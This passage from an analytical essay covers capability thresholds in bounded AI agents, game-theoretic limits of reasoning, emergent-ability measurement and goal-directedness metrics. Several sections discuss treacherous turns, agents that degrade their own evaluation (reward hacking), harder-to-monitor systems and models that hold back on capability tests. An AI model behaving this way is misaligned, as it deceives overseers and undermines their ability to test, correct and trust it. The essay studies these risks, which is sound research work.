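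Thorstad also objects to treating agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do, because the agent in the heroin example also understands that its programmers would object.

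His comparison with human motives is more persuasive. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the formula, these other values lower G below C. Whether training gives AI agents values that strong is an empirical question that can't be answered with the theorems.

### A conjectured threshold for degrading evaluation

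Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a capability threshold for a different kind of defection. Their agent divides a budget B among several aspects of its work, only some of which its evaluators measure. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. Suppose there are two equally important aspects, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the unmeasured one half as much weight as the measured one. It then spends 80 percent of its effort on the measured aspect and 20 percent on the other. A larger budget improves both aspects but doesn't change this split.

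They conjecture that above some budget B\*, the agent also starts making its work harder to evaluate. At small budgets, an extra unit of real work adds more reward than a unit spent on weakening the evaluation. Returns to real work diminish, so weakening the evaluation eventually adds more. For example, suppose e units of real work give the agent a reward of √e, and each unit spent on weakening the evaluation adds 0.05. The agent does only real work until B = 100, where one more unit of work would also add about 0.05. It spends everything beyond 100 on weakening the evaluation, so the share of the budget spent this way grows gradually past the threshold, from about 9 percent at B = 110 to half at B = 200.

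The 0.05 is an assumption, and the conjecture depends on something like it. In the objective Wang and Huang use for their proofs, the agent earns extra reward for each aspect that evaluators measure. It would lose reward if they measured fewer aspects, so it would never put resources into making that happen. Wang and Huang add a gain from weaker evaluation but don't derive it from the original model.

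Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't verified in general that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation rises steadily with the budget. If it doesn't, an agent might start weakening the evaluation at one budget and stop at a larger one, so there would be no single B\*. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves its designers worse off. In the square-root example, real work stops improving at B = 100, so any further damage to the evaluation could produce such a trap. Both conjectures are reasonable to test, but there is no evidence yet that a particular B\* exists for real systems.

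### Could tests rule this out?

A natural reply to such scenarios is that engineers can test an AI system in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher John Danaher summarized this reply and named it the safety test objection.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of a stranger who promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you test the stranger by asking for five-dollar bills. Both an altruist and a con man would hand them over, so if you thought there was a 10 percent chance that the stranger was a con man, you should still think so after the test.

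Danaher worried that on this view no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Arbital replies that the problem is limited to outward behavior over the short term. Developers might still get evidence by recording an agent's reasoning from the beginning, to catch its first thought about hiding something. But that kind of monitoring may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

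Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that a scheming agent never gives itself away. An agent that did so in 5 percent of tests would have only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 independent ones. Tests that appear to offer a real chance to defect could therefore be very informative, as long as the agent can't recognize them as tests.

Testing is more promising when an agent isn't hiding anything. A simulated supply of heroin would expose the agent in the first example immediately. But the testers would have to think of heroin first, and the argument about new options is strongest for options that nobody has imagined.

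Others doubt that capability will rise suddenly enough to surprise testers. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities quickly extend to many new areas while its good behavior doesn't, and they cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the comparison. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but for most of evolutionary history nearly all of that knowledge died with them. Human abilities took off once culture let each generation pass its knowledge on. AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove, because what a network learns stays in its weights.

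Pope's argument is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast. Gradual progress would also give testers more chances to see a bad tendency in a mild form. In Arbital's version of the smile story, the AI tickles people before it considers heroin. But an agent can cross the defection threshold without a sudden rise in capability. Its chance of success could take years to rise from 9 to 11 percent, and its behavior could still change abruptly during that time.

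A more basic objection is that trained systems may have no fixed utility function. Arbital's formal argument assumes that an agent behaves coherently enough to be described by one. But Turner and Tadepalli note that although reward changes a network during training, the finished policy may not pursue reward in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, so it may have no stable C, G and L to put into the formula.

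Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* points out that a context disaster could also affect a decision criterion that a system learned in training. This is reasonable for new options, since any rule that works on familiar choices can fail on unfamiliar ones. It is less convincing for strategic good behavior, which requires a goal that stays stable long enough to benefit from restraint now. An agent whose aims change between runs has little reason to wait for an opportunity, because a later run would use it for something else.

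## When other agents are also computing

In the defection formula, the programmers' behavior doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. When other agents are also working out what to do, each agent's best action depends on what the others choose, which can depend on how far they have reasoned. A goal alone then doesn't determine an ideal policy, and deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to one.

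### Guessing two thirds of the average

In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22.2. After k steps the choice is

50 × (2/3)<sup>k</sup>.

Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and a level-k player chooses the best reply to players at level k − 1. After ten steps the choice is 0.87, and with more steps it approaches 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone.

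Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reports that none of the 67 players in four groups chose 0 in the first round. The average choice was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25, close to the result of two steps of reasoning. A player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Almost half the players chose numbers near the result of one or two steps, and at most 10 percent went further.

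The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Their median choices fell from 28–35 in the first round to 3–10 in the last. Nagel measured each choice from the previous round's average and found that the most common depth of reasoning was still two steps. If the previous average was 20, for example, two steps lead to 8.9. The choices approached the equilibrium mainly because this starting point kept falling, so the convergence is not evidence of a growing reasoning budget.

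Larger contests gave people more time. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyzes about 7,900 entries from readers of two newspapers and a magazine, who had one or two weeks to respond. The most popular numbers were near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. The winning numbers were 13, 14.7 and 17, all close to 14.8, the result of three steps of reasoning. Readers who went one step further, to 9.9, lost, as did those who chose the equilibrium. More people chose the equilibrium than in the laboratory, but the extra time may not be the reason, because the readers were a different group and had chosen to enter.

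### A game where reasoning goes in circles

Deeper reasoning has a limit in the guessing game, but not in the game Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The natural starting point is 20, the largest sure amount. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11 after nine steps. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to 11 is the sure 20, and the cycle repeats. A player who reasons for 100 steps asks for 20, and one who reasons for 103 asks for 17. The game has no equilibrium in which both players make definite requests, but it has one in which both choose at random with particular probabilities.

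The next table compares that equilibrium with the choices of 108 economics students. The last column gives the average payoff each request would earn against those students.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium | Students | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
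| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

A player who always asked for 17, the request reached by three steps of reasoning, would have earned the most against these students, averaging 23 shekels. The students themselves averaged 20.3, almost the same as the 20 that each player expects in equilibrium, even though they chose very differently. A player who followed the equilibrium probabilities against them would also have averaged 20.3.

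The students might have stopped after three steps because each further step reduced their guaranteed payment by one shekel. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with a version in which every request below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels. Players still rarely went beyond three steps. In another version, a player who asked for 20 won the bonus if the other player asked for 11, which made 20 more attractive. The most common choice then moved from 17 to 19, so players took fewer steps when they had more reason to expect the other player to ask for 20.

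Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop reasoning because they don't believe others will take more than two steps. If so, the depth of a player's reasoning depends partly on what they expect of other people, and a larger budget wouldn't necessarily change it. The inference fits the payoffs in the table, though we can't tell from the students' written explanations how much further they could have reasoned.

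The endless cycle also depends on each player assuming that the other reasons exactly one step less. Arad and Rubinstein fitted an alternative, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player responds to a mixture of all the shallower levels. They estimated an average depth of 2.36 steps. Players who reason many steps ahead are rare in such a population, so each added step changes the mixture less, and the choice settles near 17. However, the students' explanations did not support this model.

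### Counting to the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If they play a known number of rounds, both should defect in the last one, since there is no later round in which to punish defection. Defecting in the second-to-last round then has no later consequences either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it gives two players with unlimited computation 1 point each per round.

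The argument depends on players being able to keep track of the round. A finite automaton is a simple model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, each with an action, and the opponent's last action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, needs two states.

Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players get 300 points each. A player can do better against tit-for-tat only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 301. An automaton that does this receives the same input, cooperation, before every move after its first. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would loop and never defect, so it needs 100 states. Two tit-for-tat automata are therefore in equilibrium when each player is limited to a maximum of between 2 and 99 states.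 *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition as a limit of at least 2 states and fewer than the number of rounds.

Once both players can use automata with 100 states, that pair is no longer an equilibrium, but cooperation is still possible with far larger automata if players choose among them at random. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates his 1985 theorem on this, and Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) gives Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's 1994 bounds. In the table, N is the number of rounds, k is any positive whole number and ε is any small positive number.

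| Result | Number of states | Equilibrium payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman | Both between N<sup>1/k</sup> and N<sup>k</sup> | Some equilibrium gives each player within 1/k of 3 |
| Papadimitriou and Yannakakis | At least one below 2<sup>cN</sup>, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) | Some equilibrium gives each player more than 3 − ε |
| Papadimitriou and Yannakakis | Both at least 2<sup>N−1</sup> | Exactly 1, because both always defect |

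The first two results hold only when N is large enough, and the threshold depends on k or ε. If 1,000 rounds are enough for k = 3, Neyman's theorem covers automata with between 10 and a billion states. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the second result covers cases where one player has up to about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> states, while the third applies only when both have about 10<sup>3010</sup>. Cooperation must stop being sustainable somewhere between these bounds, but the theorems don't determine where.

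Yue and Mengrui outline the proof in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. The players first make each other memorize something, which fills the memory they could otherwise use to count rounds. They then cooperate, occasionally check that the other still remembers, and punish any departure by defecting forever. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this pattern works by exhausting the automaton's memory and would collapse if there were any noise. This seriously weakens the theorems as an explanation of real cooperation, which survives many misunderstandings.

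Always defecting is an equilibrium at every size, so the theorems don't predict that limited players will cooperate either. They do show that extra memory can make both players worse off. In the cooperative equilibria, each player already makes its best reply within its limits, but once both budgets pass the upper bound, the only equilibrium left gives each player 1 instead of nearly 3.

A larger budget can do much less damage when only one player has it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a case where one player loses points for using memory and the other doesn't. The first plays tit-for-tat, because the deduction for counting rounds would exceed the gain, and the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds, the first player gets 297 points and the second gets 301, before the deduction for memory.

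### When memory has a price

A game that never ends has no last round to count to, and memory can support cooperation by making punishment possible. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, subtract a cost λ from a player's average payoff for each state in its automaton.

Even a tiny per-state penalty λ undermines some familiar strategies. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Neither ever uses its punishing state, so each can avoid a penalty of λ by removing that state. A player that removes it can then be exploited.

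The players can still cooperate if they use every state. In the simplest version, both defect in the first round as a password and then cooperate. If either defects after that, the other returns to the start and waits for the password again. With the payoffs above, each gets 3 − 2λ. A one-state player that always defects would face defection and cooperation in alternate rounds, for an average of 2.5 − λ. The two-state strategy does at least as well when λ is at most 0.5.

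Muhammad and Joseph prove that the exact threshold is the largest value, over all password lengths N, of

[N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)],

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and T for defecting against a cooperator. Here the largest value is also 0.5. Above it, no equilibrium leads to lasting mutual cooperation, and above 2 the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

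This budget threshold is exact, but it depends on the rules for changing automata. If players can replace theirs during the game, they can drop the password state once they have used it, and lasting cooperation is impossible with any positive penalty for memory. With no penalty, permanent cooperation, permanent defection and infinitely many mixtures are all equilibria, so removing the limit on memory doesn't determine what the players will do.

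### How much more computation it takes to win

In games of pure conflict, one might expect the player with more memory to win. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Suppose one player has m memory states and repeats a randomly chosen sequence of m heads and tails. There are 2<sup>m</sup> such sequences, or about a billion when m = 30.

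Neyman's survey includes Elchanan Ben-Porath's proof that, when m is large, the second player gains almost no lasting advantage if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with m. Even m<sup>10</sup> states are not enough. But if the number grows like 2.1<sup>m</sup>, the second player can try one pattern after another until it finds one that wins every round. If a series of tests raised the second player's memory tenfold each time, many of them could show almost no benefit before the player began to win nearly every round.

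### Hide-and-seek

Learning agents can also change one another's problems while they train. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The objective stayed the same, but the researchers identified six phases of strategy, each of which put new pressure on the other team to adapt. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters from several boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

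From outside, this resembles the abrupt switches that a single model can make during reinforcement learning. But the seekers' best strategy changed because the hiders changed. Suppose the seekers win with these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| | Hiders run away | Hiders build a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase | 60% | 5% |
| Seekers use ramps | 60% | 70% |

Ramps raise the seekers' chance of winning by 65 percentage points when the hiders are in a shelter, but don't help when the hiders run. No amount of extra training against hiders who run would therefore reward the seekers for using ramps. Since the same reward and training method lead to different strategies depending on the opponent, the number of training steps alone can't predict when the seekers will switch strategies.

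The seekers' score is also a poor guide to their progress. In the example, it falls from 60 percent to 5 without any change in the seekers' behavior, then rises to 70. An experimenter could separate the effect of further training from the effect of changes in the hiders by freezing the hiders at one stage and continuing to train the seekers against them. If the seekers still found a new strategy, a change in the hiders couldn't be the reason.

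## Thresholds in the agent and thresholds in the measurement

A score can change sharply while the agent stays the same, as the seekers' win rate did when the hiders built a shelter. The way a researcher turns behavior into a number can also cause a sharp change.

### Twenty steps, all correct

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of credit is p<sup>20</sup>.

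| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of failed steps | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but someone who saw only the last column might think it had suddenly learned the task.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* against many claims of "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. When they gave credit only for completely correct answers, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly.

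Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that succeeds 1.2 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of scoring zero on 50 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task. With more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gets credit for giving the right one the higher probability. As that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either this kind of grading or exact matching.

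Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps aren't independent. If a model gets all 20 steps right on 90 percent of attempts and all of them wrong on the rest, each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and so does the whole task. The formula, which assumes independence, would give a success rate of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, for the whole task.

All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. If the goal is a correct proof, a single false step means failure, so p<sup>20</sup> is the value the agent achieves and its steep rise is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric's meaning for mastery of the task matters, as well as its mathematical form. But the model in the table only gets better at the same 20 steps, so the steep rise in its score doesn't reflect a new kind of behavior.

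### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This threshold appeared whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score.

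*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps in BIG-Bench. Their score divides the total rise in performance by the median step from one model size to the next. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence under their rule. The survey reasonably calls this a jump, although four sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep, smooth climb between the last two.

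Luck in training can also affect where a jump appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and tested whether it could add longer numbers than it had seen. The runs fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. Suppose every run scores either 10 or 90 percent, and the share of high-scoring runs rises from a tenth to nine tenths as models grow. The average then rises smoothly from 18 to 82 percent, although no run scores near the average. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump, at a size that depended partly on chance.

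*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, different test questions and a different prompt, and whether anything in the model's mechanism explains it. These checks are sensible, but a smoother metric can hide a real switch, as the traveler's utility minus her information cost did when she gave up the train. Testing for a change in kind therefore requires looking at the actions as well as any score.

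### Changes in behavior and changes inside the model

A model's internals can change at different times from its behavior. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations.

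The clearest case of a mismatch is grokking. A small network learns arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. It soon memorizes the training problems but stays near chance on new ones for a long time. Then its accuracy on new problems rises sharply. Researchers worked out the general method that the finished network used and measured how strongly earlier versions used it. They found that the network's use of the method had grown gradually while accuracy on new problems stayed near chance. Accuracy jumped once the general method overtook memorization and the network shed the parts that memorized.

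The reverse also happens: an abrupt internal change can barely show in the overall score. Some parts of language models, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after "A B C A B". In one set of models, these heads formed during a short period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models suddenly got much better at using earlier text, but their overall loss showed only a small bump. One explanation for smooth overall curves is that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time. If a model learned 1,000 equally important skills this way, each jump would account for only 0.1 percent of the total improvement.

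Watching a model's internals might therefore give early warning of a new ability. But as Barez and colleagues point out, nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who already knew what the finished mechanism looked like and searched for it in earlier versions of the model. They also report that no one has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to training large language models.

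### Two ways for a bounded agent to settle

So far "settling" has meant that an agent's choices or its value stop changing. Settling is harder to define for an agent that keeps learning and remembering, because its next action may depend on everything that has happened to it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) offer two definitions in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. Their agent has a finite number of internal states, each of which includes the agent's memory, weights and everything else about it. One rule updates the state after each observation, and another chooses an action based on the state.

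An agent's minimal size at time t is the number of states in the smallest agent that could reproduce everything the original might do from then on. Behavior has converged when the minimal size stops falling. For example, an agent that tries two slot machines ten times each and then always plays the better one needs many states at first to keep count, but only one after the twentieth play.

Performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. The distortion at time t is the largest difference in expected future performance between two visits to the same internal state, counting only visits from t onward. If it is zero, the agent's expected future performance is the same every time it returns to a given state.

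In simple settings, such as a choice among slot machines with fixed odds, an agent that settles on one way of choosing converges in both senses. Abel and colleagues prove that in general either kind of convergence can come first. Two small examples show how:

- An agent always presses the same button, which pays nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that. Its minimal size is 1 from the start, but its discounted future reward keeps rising until step 100.
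- An agent alternates between two levers 100 times and then presses only the left one. Both levers always pay the same. Its distortion is zero from the start, but its minimal size is 101 at first and doesn't reach 1 until step 100.

Neither definition measures how well the agent performs. For example, an agent that always loses has zero distortion. Convergence in behavior doesn't require a constant action either, since a tit-for-tat player may need its two states forever. Every bounded agent eventually converges in behavior by this definition, because the minimal size is a positive whole number that never increases. The time of convergence and the number of remaining states are therefore more informative than whether the agent converges.

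Both definitions describe a single agent as it interacts with the world, but the first question here is what happens as the budget grows. An agent with 10 states and an agent with 1,000 may each settle and still behave differently. The best programs for Russell and Subramanian's slower and faster machines also differed, although each program was fixed from the start.

### One policy, many goals

Even a complete record of an agent's settled behavior may not reveal its goal, because the same actions can be a poor attempt at one goal and a perfect attempt at another. The record therefore may not show whether the agent has crossed a threshold between limited and ideal pursuit.

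Take the agent that can stay and earn 1 per step, or leave, earn nothing for five steps and then earn 3 per step. Suppose it stays. All of these explanations fit:

| Goal | Planning method |
|---|---|
| As much reward as possible in the long run | Looks only seven steps ahead |
| Reward discounted by 0.8 per step | Ideal |
| As little reward as possible | Looks seven steps ahead and picks what its goal ranks lowest |
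| Staying where it is | Ideal |
| Anything at all | Ignores the goal and stays |

The first agent fails to achieve its goal because its budget is too small. The second achieves its goal perfectly by staying, because at a discount factor of 0.8 staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 4.9.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They define a planner as a rule that turns a goal into a policy. For any policy and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that policy, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the same policy. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

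Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't let us distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the goal. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. An explanation whose planner ignores the goal is only slightly longer than the policy, so it is always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the third row of the table, also adds very little length.

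These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behavior is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because a full account of human biases would need so much detail.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine would need some of them too, but they don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless.

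### Adding assumptions and varying the budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer an agent's goal and budget together by assuming that the agent runs a particular kind of search and may stop early. In their illustration, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to find. When finding the orange star takes a longer search, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the orange star is no further away. No fixed rewards for the two stars could explain both choices if the agent planned perfectly, but a limited search can.

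The method almost perfectly recovered the budgets of five simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a standard model that treats mistakes as random noise. This test favored the method because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure it assumed. The evidence from people is more convincing. Budgets inferred from human data, including chess games, correlated with measures of skill and difficulty.

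Economists face a similar problem when they infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that someone who buys one product may not have noticed the other. They propose recording the person's provisional choice at each moment of thinking. If a shopper switches from one jacket to another, and she always keeps the best she has seen, she must prefer the second. In a related experiment, Caplin, Dean and Daniel Martin rewarded people for revealing these provisional choices. Most people looked at the options one at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough, much like Simon's house seller.

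An experimenter who controls the budget can do something similar with an artificial agent. In the table's example, the agent that wants long-run reward leaves if it can look eight steps ahead instead of seven, while the ideal agent with a discount factor of 0.8 stays. Changing the payoffs also separates them. If leaving eventually pays 3.1 per step, the seven-step planner still stays, since staying earns 7 over those steps and leaving earns 6.2, but the discounting agent now leaves.

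The theorem still applies to both experiments, because the budget becomes one more feature of the situation. The agent's behavior across all budgets is then a larger policy, which again fits any goal under some planner. Such an experiment is informative only if the extra budget changes how well the agent searches without changing its goal. That assumption is safe for a chess engine whose search depth is a number in its code, but less safe for a language model, because a prompt that asks for longer reasoning may also change how the model interprets its task.

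### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the goal predicts the system's behavior. They model the system as a tilted version of a random policy and choose the β that fits best. For one decision among n options, the measure is

goal-directedness = E[log π<sub>β</sub>(a)] + log n,

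where π<sub>β</sub>(a) is the probability that the fitted model gives to the action a that the system takes. A random policy scores 0.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 nats if it finds the cheese 80 percent of the time and 0.69 if it always does. By the same formula, it would score 0.02 at 60 percent, 0.49 at 95 percent and 0.64 at 99 percent. The measure rises smoothly, so it has no natural cutoff between limited and ideal pursuit.

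The explanations that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann also arise here. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the fitted β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. They also acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. Their remedy is to consider only goals about outcomes, such as who gets the cheese, and this restriction is a normative assumption stated mathematically.

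A low score can also mean that the system is incapable of doing better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, the model can measure accurately enough to average 17, and its towers actually average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then 0.75. A model that measured badly would score 1 if its towers were as tall as its measuring ability allowed, even if they were short.

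Most of the eight models tested in early 2025, all now out of date, scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks. The models often took too few measurements when estimating heights was only part of a larger task. Distinguishing a model's capability from how fully it uses that capability is useful, because an increase in either could look like the effect of a larger budget. However, the measure relies on separate tests of each ability, and a model that also holds back in those tests will seem less capable and more goal-directed than it is.

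Looking inside the model adds evidence that behavior can't provide. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Judging from behavior alone, the model could have had a minor goal of collecting keys, or it could have misunderstood what the key was for.

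The researchers also decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, including positions for itself and the goal. Its actions were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look aimless may therefore be reasonable attempts to reach the goal, based on a wrong estimate of its position. The map didn't explain why the key attracted the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just a full stomach, and a researcher has to decide which of these count as different goals. They conclude that the measures describe how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but a model that fits well can still make true or false predictions. Researchers don't need to distinguish goals that predict the same actions in every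 situation. The difficult cases are goals that lead to the same actions at every budget tested so far but to different actions at a larger one. With 100 search steps, the agent that wants people to smile and an agent that wants them to be happy would both write comedy, and only a much longer search would show the difference.
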